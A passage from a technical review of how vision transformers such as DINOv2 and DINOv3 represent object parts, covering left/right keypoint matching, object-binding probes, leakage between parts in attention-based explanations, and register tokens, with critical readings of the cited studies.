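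The repair requires outside information about which keypoints are mirror images of each other, because flipping a picture makes a left paw look like a right paw. When Wang tested a version of the repair on DINOv3, PCK rose from 61.1 to 63.9 with this information and fell to 55.6 without it.

Training with keypoint labels works better. With it, the small network in GeoAware-SC scored 77.4 on the same difficult cases, and pretraining on a separate collection of animal poses raised the score to 82.3.

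Mariotti and colleagues used weaker labels, which give only the rough direction of the camera relative to each object. They add a network that maps each patch to a point on a sphere representing the object's surface. Training encourages the network to put views from different directions on different sides of the sphere, to keep distant patches apart, and to preserve orientation, so that a point to the right of another stays on its right. To match parts, they combine the sphere with DINOv2's own features, which they weight more heavily.

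This raised DINOv2's PCK from 56.2 to 63.6 and its KAP from 46.5 to 51.5. PCK rose by 21.0 points for buses and 15.7 for cars, but fell by 4.3 for people, whose shape fits a sphere poorly. Without the orientation rule, PCK was 56.0, no better than DINOv2 alone.

### The arrangement of parts

A network could confuse left and right and still represent how parts fit together, since a mirrored wolf has its ears and legs in the usual places. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested sensitivity to arrangement with pictures made of 16 square pieces. The pieces might, for example, form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produced each pair by working towards both animals at once. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only registers which pieces are present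 can't identify both correctly.

The score is the share of 72 pairs in which the network identifies both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would get both right in about one of every 81 pairs.

| Network | Training | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B | captions | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-G | captions | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | no labels | 61.1 |
| Supervised ViT-B | class labels | 23.6 |
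| ResNet-50 | class labels | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 | class labels | 5.5 |

ImageNet accuracy predicts these scores poorly. SigLIP and the supervised ViT both classify about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagrams. BagNet-33, a convolutional network that uses only regions up to 33 pixels wide, still gets 61% on ImageNet, so a network can recognize many objects from local detail without representing how the pieces fit together. Its low anagram score suggests that the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer.

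Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block at a time to find out why DINOv2 succeeds. When each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, performance dropped sharply, especially for blocks in the middle of the network. When they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches, performance changed little. The supervised ViT depended less on distant patches. DINOv2 evidently uses information exchanged between distant patches to recognize these animals.

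They also measured how similar a network's representations of two images were at each layer. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more similar than two wolves made of different pieces. By the last layers, the two wolves were more similar and sharing pieces made no difference, whereas ResNet-50 showed no such switch at any layer.

These results concern arrangement but not quite parts, because a square piece may contain half an ear in one picture and some of a leg in another. Doshi and colleagues note that their test concerns whole objects and does not directly examine how parts combine. For DINOv2, the answers also come from a classifier trained with labels on top of the network. A correct answer shows that the layout affected the image-level output, but it does not show that the vector at an ear encodes where the ear sits on the head.

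### Features or matching

On one reading, the swapped parts reveal a limit in what the network represents. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, "ear" can correctly describe a patch whichever ear it shows. But a dog's left and right ears have fixed positions relative to the rest of its body. A network that represents only "ear" leaves out this part of the object's structure, much as an Othello model would if it recorded how many black discs were on the board but not where they were.

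The other interpretation is that nearest-neighbour matching causes the failure. Cosine similarity can miss information that a trained probe could recover, as in Zhu and colleagues' retrieval tests. Here, a strong signal about position may outweigh a weaker one about side.

Wang's experiment with MARCO gives this second reading some support. MARCO's final trained step, its upsampling head, turns a 60 by 60 grid of vectors into a finer one. Wang compared the vectors before and after this step in cases where position favours the wrong part, and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 84.6%. Averaging the finer grid back to 60 by 60 still gave 84.4%, so resolution doesn't explain the gain. The head's only input is the original grid, so that grid must already have contained the information that cosine similarity missed.

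However, Cuttano and colleagues trained both the head and the layers inserted into DINOv2 on labelled keypoints, so the information in the grid may come from that training rather than from DINOv2 itself. GeoAware-SC's results are similarly hard to attribute to DINOv2, because the method also uses Stable Diffusion's features, which distinguish left from right well on their own.

The spherical maps are better evidence, since they start from frozen DINOv2 features alone. Their gains on buses and cars suggest that the features contain enough information to separate the sides of an object. But the added network uses self-attention over all the patches, so it can use the position of the headlights to identify a wheel as the left one. The information may therefore be spread across the image and not present in the vector at the wheel.

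The most plausible account is that a single DINOv2 vector identifies the kind of part well but only weakly indicates whether it is the left or right one, while the full set of vectors for an image contains enough information to tell. If so, nearest-neighbour scores underestimate what the network as a whole encodes about side, but only slightly underestimate what a single patch encodes. A linear probe could check this by predicting the side from one frozen vector at a time, tested only on cases where the part's position suggests the wrong side.

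## Whether the model records which patches belong to one object

When one dog stands partly in front of another, a part detector can label every visible leg without identifying which dog it belongs to. A visual system has to work out which features belong together as well as which ones are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Yihao Li, Saeed Salehi and two colleagues tested whether a probe can determine from two patch tokens if the patches lie on the same object. (The first author of the Othello study is a different Li.)

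### A probe for pairs of patches

Let *x* and *y* be two patch tokens from the same layer, and let σ be the function that turns any number into a probability. The study compared four kinds of probe:

- The linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b)$.
- The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies the tokens number by number and computes $\sigma(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b)$.
- The full quadratic probe, $\sigma(x^\top W y + b)$, can multiply any number in one token by any number in the other.
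- The pointwise probe first sorts each patch on its own, either into classes or into individual objects. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that the two patches belong to group *c*, its score is $\sum_c p_c q_c$.

The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. Li, Salehi and colleagues take its advantage over the linear probe as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form, but the linear probe could hardly have succeeded. Suppose one number in every token is 1 on the first dog and −1 on the second. The two patches' numbers add up to 2 or −2 if they are on the same dog and 0 if they are on different dogs, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the two cases. A quadratic probe can separate them using the product, which is 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. A linear probe of this kind would therefore fail even if each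 patch held a very simple record of which individual it belonged to.

The better reason to use a quadratic probe is that attention has the same form. Before scaling, the attention score between two tokens is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If a probe can read the same-object relation this way, the next layer could in principle use it to decide where each patch gets its information.

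The researchers trained the probes on ADE20K photographs, each cut into 1,369 patches. They used pairs drawn from 64 randomly chosen patches at a time. A probe that always answered "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The table shows the best layer of each network, with depth running from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Network | Depth of best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
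| DINOv2, large | 0.78 | 90.2 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.77 | 88.8 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.82 | 87.5 |
| DINOv2, small | 1.00 | 86.7 |
| Supervised, large | 0.39 | 84.2 |
| CLIP, large | 0.65 | 82.9 |
| MAE, large | 0.13 | 76.3 |

In one published example, the probe on the large DINOv2 separates overlapping deer and links disconnected regions of the same deer.

The spread between networks shows that a quadratic probe can't build the relation from just any features. The probe trained on MAE's tokens, with the same procedure and labels, gained less than four points. But the study reports no results for an untrained network or for shuffled labels, so we can't tell how much of the other networks' scores comes from training the probe.

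The comparison with a simpler baseline, cosine similarity, is also hard to interpret. Cosine similarity, with only a bias to train, did worse than the quadratic probe, but its printed formula has a minus sign that would give similar patches a *lower* same-object score. Either the formula is misprinted or the baseline was bound to fail.

### Nearness and shared class

Two patches on one object are usually close together and always share a class, so a probe could score well by detecting nearness and class alone. A single threshold on what the study calls "patch embedding distance" is right for 77.2% of pairs, slightly more than MAE's probe. (The phrase could mean distance in the picture or distance between the vectors.)

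The bigger problem is that the ADE20K test contains few pairs of patches from different objects of the same category. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test in *Objects as Addresses* and found that such pairs made up only 1.0% of it, so a probe that got all of them wrong would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The 90.2% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that a probe can tell which of two dogs a leg belongs to.

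Li, Salehi and colleagues looked at this case in a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it mostly kept the cars apart, and in the last layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Over those last layers, a linear probe became worse at recovering each patch's coordinates. The two changes may well be connected, because the researchers prove that attention gives identical outputs for two patches with the same pixels and the same position embedding, so only position can distinguish exact copies.

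Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured both effects on many photographs, using similar probes trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. For two patches of one object a distance *d* apart, the probability of the answer "same" roughly follows

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

With DINOv3 and objects covering at least 64 patches, it falls from 0.74 for patches less than 3 steps apart to 0.50 for patches more than 22 steps apart. The curve is nearly the same for smaller objects. Large objects are harder because they contain more distant pairs. In one measurement, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

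Singal's probes were also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of one class than two objects of different classes, even after matching for distance. A cosine-similarity rule with a tuned threshold had a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Singal attributes the difference to the network's representation of binding, but it could equally come from the probe's training. If most different-object pairs in training also differ in class, the probe can learn to treat a shared class as stronger evidence of a shared object than the raw vectors warrant.

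None of these labels refers to parts. An ear and a paw count as "same", just as two patches of fur do, so a probe could classify every pair correctly without distinguishing an ear from a paw. Singal used ADE20K's part labels to check pairs such as a mug's handle and the rest of the mug. The probe grouped these as often as it grouped two patches drawn from the whole mug. This is correct for binding, but it doesn't show whether the network represents the handle as a separate part.

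### Shuffling the binding component

In the second half of their study, Li, Salehi and colleagues assume that each patch token *h* is the sum of a feature component *f*, which encodes what the patch shows, and a binding component *b*, which encodes the patches it belongs with:

$$h = f + b$$

If two patches look identical but lie on different objects, subtracting one from the other should nearly cancel their feature components and leave the difference between their binding components. The researchers tested this with four copies of a red car, labelled A to D. They subtracted each patch of car A from the matching patch of B, C and D, and the differences formed three clearly separate clusters. They conclude that the network gives each object its own binding vector.

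But position alone could produce the same clusters. Every patch of car B is displaced from its counterpart in car A by the same amount, so if the tokens encode coordinates roughly linearly, the differences between corresponding tokens will all be alike.

Exact copies are rare in ordinary photographs, so the researchers computed the binding component with the probe's own matrix, as $b = h^\top W$. Using a picture of two identical cars and a boat, they compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. The correlations in the middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201. Their squares show that the scores account for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. A correlation this weak could arise if attention simply favoured nearby or similar patches.

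In a more direct test, an ablation at layer 18 of the large DINOv2, the researchers randomly shuffled binding components between patches, so that a patch on a dog might receive the component of a patch on the sofa. They retrained linear layers to label object classes and outline individual objects, and measured DINO's training loss.

| Share shuffled | Object classes (mIoU) | Individual objects (mIoU) | DINO loss |
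|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |

The score for individual objects fell by 20% and the score for classes by 11%, as one would expect if the component mainly concerned individual objects. However, the study reports no control that shuffles another component of the same size, so the drops may reflect general damage. Swapping any useful information between patches should harm segmentation, and the probe's matrix probably picks out class and position too, since patches that share a class or lie close together are more likely to belong to the same object. The rise in DINO's loss could also reflect general damage, and the study left out the patch-level part of DINOv2's loss.

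They also tried the opposite edit, replacing each patch's binding component with the average over its true object. This raised the score for individual objects from 35.14 to 37.02 but slightly lowered the score for classes, to 43.59. Because the edit used outlines drawn by people, it gave the network part of the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

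### Heads that separate individuals

Sabri and colleagues designed a test without the two shortcuts. Every pair comes from objects of one category, and same-object and different-object pairs occur equally often at each distance and direction. They trained no probe. They compared the vectors and attention weights that eight base-size ViTs already compute, using labels only to choose the layer and head. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results on photographs from PASCAL VOC that played no part in the choice:

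| Network | Similarity of patch tokens | Attention between patches |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.627 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.795 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.810 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.779 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.648 |

MAE was last in the pair probe but is now level with DINOv3 at the top. Its low score on ADE20K may therefore reflect weak information about class more than a failure to separate objects, though that test used a larger version of MAE. The original DINO, which produced the part clusters, is near the bottom, so we can't assume that its successors' results on binding also apply to it.

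To see what the selected heads do, Sabri and colleagues calculated the average place from which each patch draws its information. They call this the patch's attention address. If $p_j$ is the position of patch *j* and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ the attention weight that patch *i* gives it, the address is

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j$$

Patches of one individual tend to share an address even when they look different. The researchers tested this on 215 photographs that each showed several people. They compared pairs of patches from the same person with pairs from two people, matched for distance and direction. For example, a same-person pair might combine one person's head and torso, and the matching pair one person's head and another's torso. In DINOv2, the address separated the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for similarity of patch tokens. This test most directly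 measures whether the model records which person a body part belongs to, and the result for DINOv2 is fairly clear. A tendency to read from nearby patches doesn't explain the shared addresses. On the VOC pairs, addresses from an artificial pattern based only on distance scored 0.518, against 0.870 for the real ones.

Sabri and colleagues had found that one component of each query directs attention to a region of the picture, largely regardless of what is there. They then replaced this component in the query of a patch on person A with the same component from a patch on person B. The head's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Random edits of the same size that left the component unchanged gave −0.49, a control that the shuffling experiment lacks. The effect was weaker in two later heads that also separate individuals, where attention shifted slightly towards B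 but remained higher on A.

DINOv2 thus seems to distinguish individuals partly by their position. This should work well for two people standing side by side. The study includes a few pictures in which the head still separates overlapping animals, but it reports no score for such cases.

Continuous outlines may help the model record which patches belong to one object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches to break up the blobs' edges. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so continuous edges are one cue among several. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when an edge continues from one patch into the next. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often reduced probe accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, and this difference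 was often larger than when random heads were disabled. The main figure shows the layer with the most selective effect for each network, which makes the result look stronger than it would across all layers.

### Features and relations of whole objects

Knowing which patches go together is not quite the same as knowing which features do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made pictures of 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. They measured how much of the uncertainty about which colour-shape combinations were present a probe could remove. If *O* lists the combinations and *Z* is the network's representation, this share is

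$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. For the large DINOv2, it was 48.5% with the [CLS] token and 92.2% with all the patch tokens. Probes could read the separate colours and shapes about equally well from either, so what the [CLS] token mostly lacks is how they combine. The high score for patch tokens doesn't require much binding between patches, though, because a single token may hold both the colour and the shape of the object at its location.

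In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied a later step, comparing one object with another. They fine-tuned ViTs to judge whether two small objects had the same shape and colour. In a harder task, the ViTs had to judge whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that both pairs were "same" or both were "different". In CLIP, patches mainly attended to their own object in the first half of the network, then to the other object. DINOv2 followed a similar sequence, but DINO and MAE didn't.

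The researchers tested what the early layers contribute by training a method to find the directions that encode colour or shape, then copying their contents from one object to another. In CLIP's early layers, copying only the colour could change the answer from "different" to "same". Copying from an irrelevant object did no better than chance, which is evidence that the changed answers did not come from general disruption. The edits stopped working from about layer 5 onwards.

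In the harder task, they trained a linear probe to read whether a single pair was "same" or "different", then added the probe's direction for the opposite answer to the pair's tokens. At layer 5, this edit changed CLIP's final answer accordingly, while adding the direction for the pair's existing answer had little effect. In deeper layers the edit failed even though the probe remained accurate, so the information was still readable there but those tokens no longer affected the answer in the same way. The edit also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and a supervised ViT.

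These networks had learned the tasks from labelled examples, so the comparison did not emerge from pretraining alone. Pretraining clearly helped, though. On the harder task, every pretrained network scored at least 87.7%, while one trained from scratch scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. The images also made binding easy, because each object sat apart from the others on a white background and no patch contained pieces of two objects. On realistic renderings of objects on a table, without further training, CLIP judged 93.9% of the simple pairs correctly and DINOv2 only 48.0%.

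## How much of a part's representation comes from the rest of the object

Self-attention mixes information between patches, so a token at a bird's wing could also encode the colour of the head. When people speak of a network's representation of the wing, they usually assume that the vectors there describe only the wing.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this intra-object leakage. They measured it by testing how well a probe can predict one part's properties from the features at another part.

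### Reading the head from the wing

CUB's labels include 248 attributes of specific bird parts, such as a hooked bill or blue wings, and CelebA's include 32 attributes of specific face parts, such as a big nose. Aniraj and colleagues divided each bird or face into parts with PDiscoFormer and computed one vector for each part. They then trained a linear probe on each part's vector to predict all the attributes, including those of the other parts.

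If the wing's vector describes only the wing, it should predict wing colour better than the head's vector does. Part specificity measures this advantage. For a body part *g*,

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

where $K_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match *g*, $K_g^-$ contains the others, and $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision with which part *k* predicts the attributes of *g*. The final score is the average over body parts.

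Suppose the method has found a head, a wing and a tail, and the probes predict wing attributes with a precision of 0.40 from the wing, 0.38 from the head and 0.36 from the tail. The head and tail average 0.37, so the specificity for the wing is 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03, which means the wing's own features predict its attributes barely better than those of the other parts.

A low score could also come from the birds themselves. A crow's black head is a good clue to the colour of its wings, and a probe could use that clue without any leakage. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed the part vectors in two ways. If *R* is the set of patches in a part, *x* the image and *f* the network, then

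$$z_{\text{late}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} f(x)_i \qquad\qquad z_{\text{early}} = f(x_R)$$

In late masking, the network processes the whole image before the vectors in *R* are averaged. In early masking, every layer blocks attention between the part and the rest of the image, so the wing's vector can't contain information from the head's pixels. If early masking gives 0.39 for the wing, 0.32 for the head and 0.30 for the tail, specificity rises to 0.08, and the gap between 0.08 and 0.03 is a sign of leakage.

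| Encoder | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
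| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

All seven encoders with both scores are more specific under early masking, including CLIPpy and DenseSSL, whose designers tried to keep features local. SelfPatch and SAM have no early-masking score because the test needs a [CLS] token, which they lack. On CUB, only DINOv3's score roughly triples, although Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase as about threefold. The original DINO's score rises by just over half. On CelebA, the scores rise by a factor of 4 to 15. The increase is probably smaller on CUB because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated, whereas wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling.

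The test has two weaknesses. Specificity is a difference between two precisions, so an encoder whose probes do badly on every part will get a low score, which may be why MAE's score barely changes on CUB. Early masking also appears to use a separate [CLS] token for each part, whereas late masking averages patch tokens. But a better summary vector should help with the matching part and the other parts alike, so this difference is unlikely to explain the large gap on faces.

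An object's representation also includes information from the background. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Even with the bird's true outline as the mask, a classifier with late masking got only 84.0% right on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 97.2% for early masking.

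### Chest X-rays and a second pass

Leakage matters most where people need to know what a prediction is based on. For example, a network might detect a collapsed lung from the drain doctors have already inserted, while its explanation attributes the prediction to the lung.

In their 2026 study, Aniraj and colleagues used X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the evidence for ten kinds of finding. For each finding, they picked the discovered part that predicted it most strongly and checked whether that part overlapped the outline. With RAD-DINO, a ViT trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases under late masking and 62% under early masking. More than half of this gain comes from collapsed lungs, where the score rose from 40% to 90%. All the encoders' scores for that finding are multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten X-rays showed it.

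The proposed remedy runs the image through a ViT twice. The first pass finds the parts, and the second processes each part separately, with attention blocked between parts. The two stages are trained together using attribute labels. On the X-rays, the overlap score rose from 58% to 76%. The discovered parts also matched the annotated ones better, with ARI on CUB rising from 50.3 to 73.9.

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the better parts to the information available to the second pass. With leakage, a mask can shrink to a small patch because attention has already brought in information from around it, but without leakage the mask has to cover everything needed for the prediction. However, the X-ray test counts any overlap, so larger masks would raise that score even if the network's reasoning hadn't improved.

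Isolating the parts reduced the precision of attribute prediction from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces but only from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds. Adding the predictions of the two stages gave 73.9 on faces and 36.3 on birds, better than either stage alone, so the context contains useful information that the isolated parts lack.

### Classifiers that credit their decisions to parts

Some interpretable image classifiers compare regions of a photograph with learned examples of parts, called prototypes, and calculate how much each region contributed to the decision. In a photograph of a bird, for example, these contributions are misleading if the features at a region describe the whole bird.

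Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested six such classifiers by encoding each explained region alone, with all other patches removed from the sequence. They then retrained the last layers of each network under the same restriction. These are the accuracies on CUB:

| Classifier | Full attention | Regions isolated | Retrained in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
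| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| IsoPartFormer (base) | 92.2 | – | 90.7 |
| IsoPartFormer (giant) | 92.6 | – | 91.9 |

The first five lose between 33 and 82 points. SOP, which already encodes groups of patches separately, loses five.

A second test works on the pixels. If $e_n(x)$ is the evidence that a classifier credits to region *n* of image *x*, and $x_{-n}$ is the image with that region painted over, then

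$$\text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns 6 points of evidence to the wing region and 4 to the head region. It still assigns 5 to the wing region when the wing is painted over, and 3 to the head region when the head is painted over. Together, the two regions keep 8 of their 10 points, or 80% of the evidence, without the parts themselves being visible.

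When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part's region in the image's mean colour, the first five classifiers retained between 66% and 86% of the evidence for that part. Some of this may not be leakage. ProtoViT retained 82%, but its evidence for the part also changed by only 10% when they painted over all the *other* explained regions. ProtoViT's regions together cover only about 16% of the image, so most of the image stayed visible in both tests. The retained evidence could come from outside these regions, or the score could contain a large constant.

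The comparison with their own model, IsoPartFormer, is cleaner. The model finds the bird with the clustering method of Amir and colleagues, divides it into six parts and encodes each part alone. Its score for a species is an exact sum of terms for single parts and pairs of parts. IsoPartFormer retained 5.9% of the evidence, while the same design with full attention retained 86.0%, so for this model attention accounts for nearly all of the difference.

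Isolating the parts lowered the giant version's accuracy on CUB by only 0.7 points. Blocking attention within each pair left accuracy unchanged at 91.8%, so even the pair terms don't depend on information passing between parts. A network can therefore recognize bird species well without mixing information between parts, although ordinary ViTs do mix it.

### Leakage or unfamiliar input

A classifier trained on whole photographs might fail on an isolated wing because the image is unlike its training data, even if it normally relies on the right parts.

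In one control, Tomczyk and colleagues encoded the whole image as a single isolated region. This reproduced the published accuracy of most classifiers, so the procedure itself does not lower it. Accuracy then fell steadily as they split the image into more regions. For the classifier with non-parametric prototypes, it fell from 87.8% with one region to 56.5% with five. In another control, they cut the same patches into five compact chunks by position, ignoring the model's own parts, and accuracy still fell to 64.3%. This is consistent with fragments of any kind disrupting the network.

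Retraining separates the two explanations better. PDiscoFormer regained 29 of the 33 points of accuracy it had lost, so most of its initial loss probably came from unfamiliar input. ProtoPNet regained 12 of 40, and ProtoViT 15 of 82. ProtoViT's own regions are small, and when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it IsoPartFormer's larger parts instead, its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%. Small regions evidently explain only part of its loss.

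Tomczyk and colleagues also cite SOP as evidence that isolation doesn't reduce the accuracy of a classifier without leakage. This is a weak control because SOP's groups of patches overlap almost completely, so each isolated group still contains nearly everything in the others. Tomczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the loss in accuracy isn't the share of the decision due to leakage.

Their most informative comparison for the claim about object parts freezes a giant DINOv2 and trains only the prototypes on top. Accuracy was 89.9% with full attention and 89.2% with isolated parts, so the pretrained network gives usable vectors for isolated parts. The unfamiliarity therefore seems to affect mainly the classifiers built on top. With full attention, 8.2% of a part's evidence changed when the other parts were removed, and this rose to 20.4% after fine-tuning on species labels. This suggests that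 some of the leakage in finished classifiers comes from fine-tuning rather than from DINOv2 itself.

### Patches that describe the whole image

An extreme form of leakage occurs in the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2.4% of the patch tokens in the giant DINOv2 have an unusually large norm (vector length). These outliers mostly lie in uniform areas such as sky, where a patch looks like its neighbours.

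A linear probe on a single token identified the token's position 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for outliers. But a probe identified bird species 84.9% of the time from one randomly chosen outlier, compared with 18.6% from a normal token and 91.3% from the [CLS] token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses patches that contain little information as storage for information about the whole image.

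Registers are extra learned tokens that give the model somewhere else to store this information. They are added to the sequence at the start and discarded at the end. When DINOv2 was trained with registers, the outliers disappeared, and a method that uses its features to find objects located 55.4% of objects on one benchmark, up from 35.3% without registers.

This defect doesn't explain the original part clusters, since Darcet and colleagues found no such outliers in the first DINO. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that result and the main findings for the giant DINOv2. They also found outliers in some small networks, although Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers to large size and long training.

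Later work traces the outliers to specific steps inside the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that create them and redirects these neurons' activity to an extra token without retraining. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) found an earlier step in the large DINOv2, where the affected patches draw heavily on the [CLS] token a few layers before their norms grow. When they stopped all patches from drawing on [CLS], the outliers' average norm fell by 76%, compared with 8% for ordinary background patches.

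Registers don't stop information about the object from spreading to other patches. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the [CLS] token lies within a box around the object. For a supervised ViT, the rate was 42.7% without registers and 41.5% with them. It was 45.3% for the original DINO, which has no outliers, and 71.1% for a convolutional network trained with the same method.

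Registers can also make attention maps misleading. In Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, the giant DINOv2 model's attention maps look clean, but its image-level output comes mainly from the registers. In the small and base models, the patches still account for nearly all of that output.

Storing information in background patches is a separate problem from leakage between parts. DINOv3 has registers and the original DINO has no outliers, but both had low part specificity in the tests on birds and faces.

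One result that seems to connect the two problems probably doesn't. Tomczyk and colleagues encoded only the regions that the classifier with non-parametric prototypes treats as background. With the giant DINOv2, it still classified 90.0% of images correctly by species, compared with 9.3% from the foreground alone. The regions labelled "background" probably contained the birds, since scenery could hardly identify 200 species that well. Tomczyk and colleagues instead infer that the larger network's evidence is in background tokens, but tokens encoded without the bird can't have received anything from it through attention.

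### Knowing the part and knowing its context

Leakage is a serious fault for explanations. Saying "this is a blackbird because of its wing" is wrong if the evidence at the wing came from the head, even if the highlighted area neatly covers the wing.

Low specificity does less to weaken the claim that a ViT represents object parts. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires that a simple function can read the part from the activations, but it allows the activations at a patch to contain other information too. "The wing of a red-winged blackbird" is a good description of a wing even though it also names the bird. Aniraj and colleagues' probes predict colours and shapes, not which part a patch belongs to, so a part could be perfectly readable from a vector whose specificity is near zero.

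Context may even be necessary to identify a part, since a patch of plain black feathers could belong to a wing or a tail and only its surroundings can distinguish the two. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off for whole images. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer made the most [CLS]-like patch fall on the object more often (59.8% of images instead of 50.1%), but reduced classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) likewise reports that features from early layers match the object's location better but are much worse for labelling the object at each patch.

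Context can also override what is at the patch, which is harder to reconcile with a faithful description of the scene. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a similar species. The new part favoured its own species in 65% of cases in the isolated model but only 11% with full attention, while the share favouring the original bird's species rose from 3% to 86%. The network had been fine-tuned to name species, which rewards agreement between parts, so a frozen DINO might preserve more of what is at each patch.

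## Features inside the model and the effect of editing them

Clusters and probes work on a patch's whole vector, so they don't show whether the network has a separate unit for "ear" or spreads that information over hundreds of numbers that also encode fur, outline and position. If there is a separate unit, researchers can switch it off and check whether the output changes as it should when an ear is missing.

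### Part detectors in convolutional networks

Researchers had found units that respond to object parts in convolutional networks before vision transformers existed. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares the region where a unit is most active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts, materials and colours. It gives the unit the label whose outlines best overlap that region. Some units matched parts, although the networks had learned only from labels for whole images.

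In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues examined the weights between units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. One unit that responds to cars has positive connections to window features in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel features in the lower part. Because these weights depend on position, the unit encodes something about how a car's parts are arranged as well as which parts it has.

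ViTs are harder to read this way. Their attention weights change with every image, and their neurons more often respond to several unrelated things.

### Labelling neurons in vision transformers

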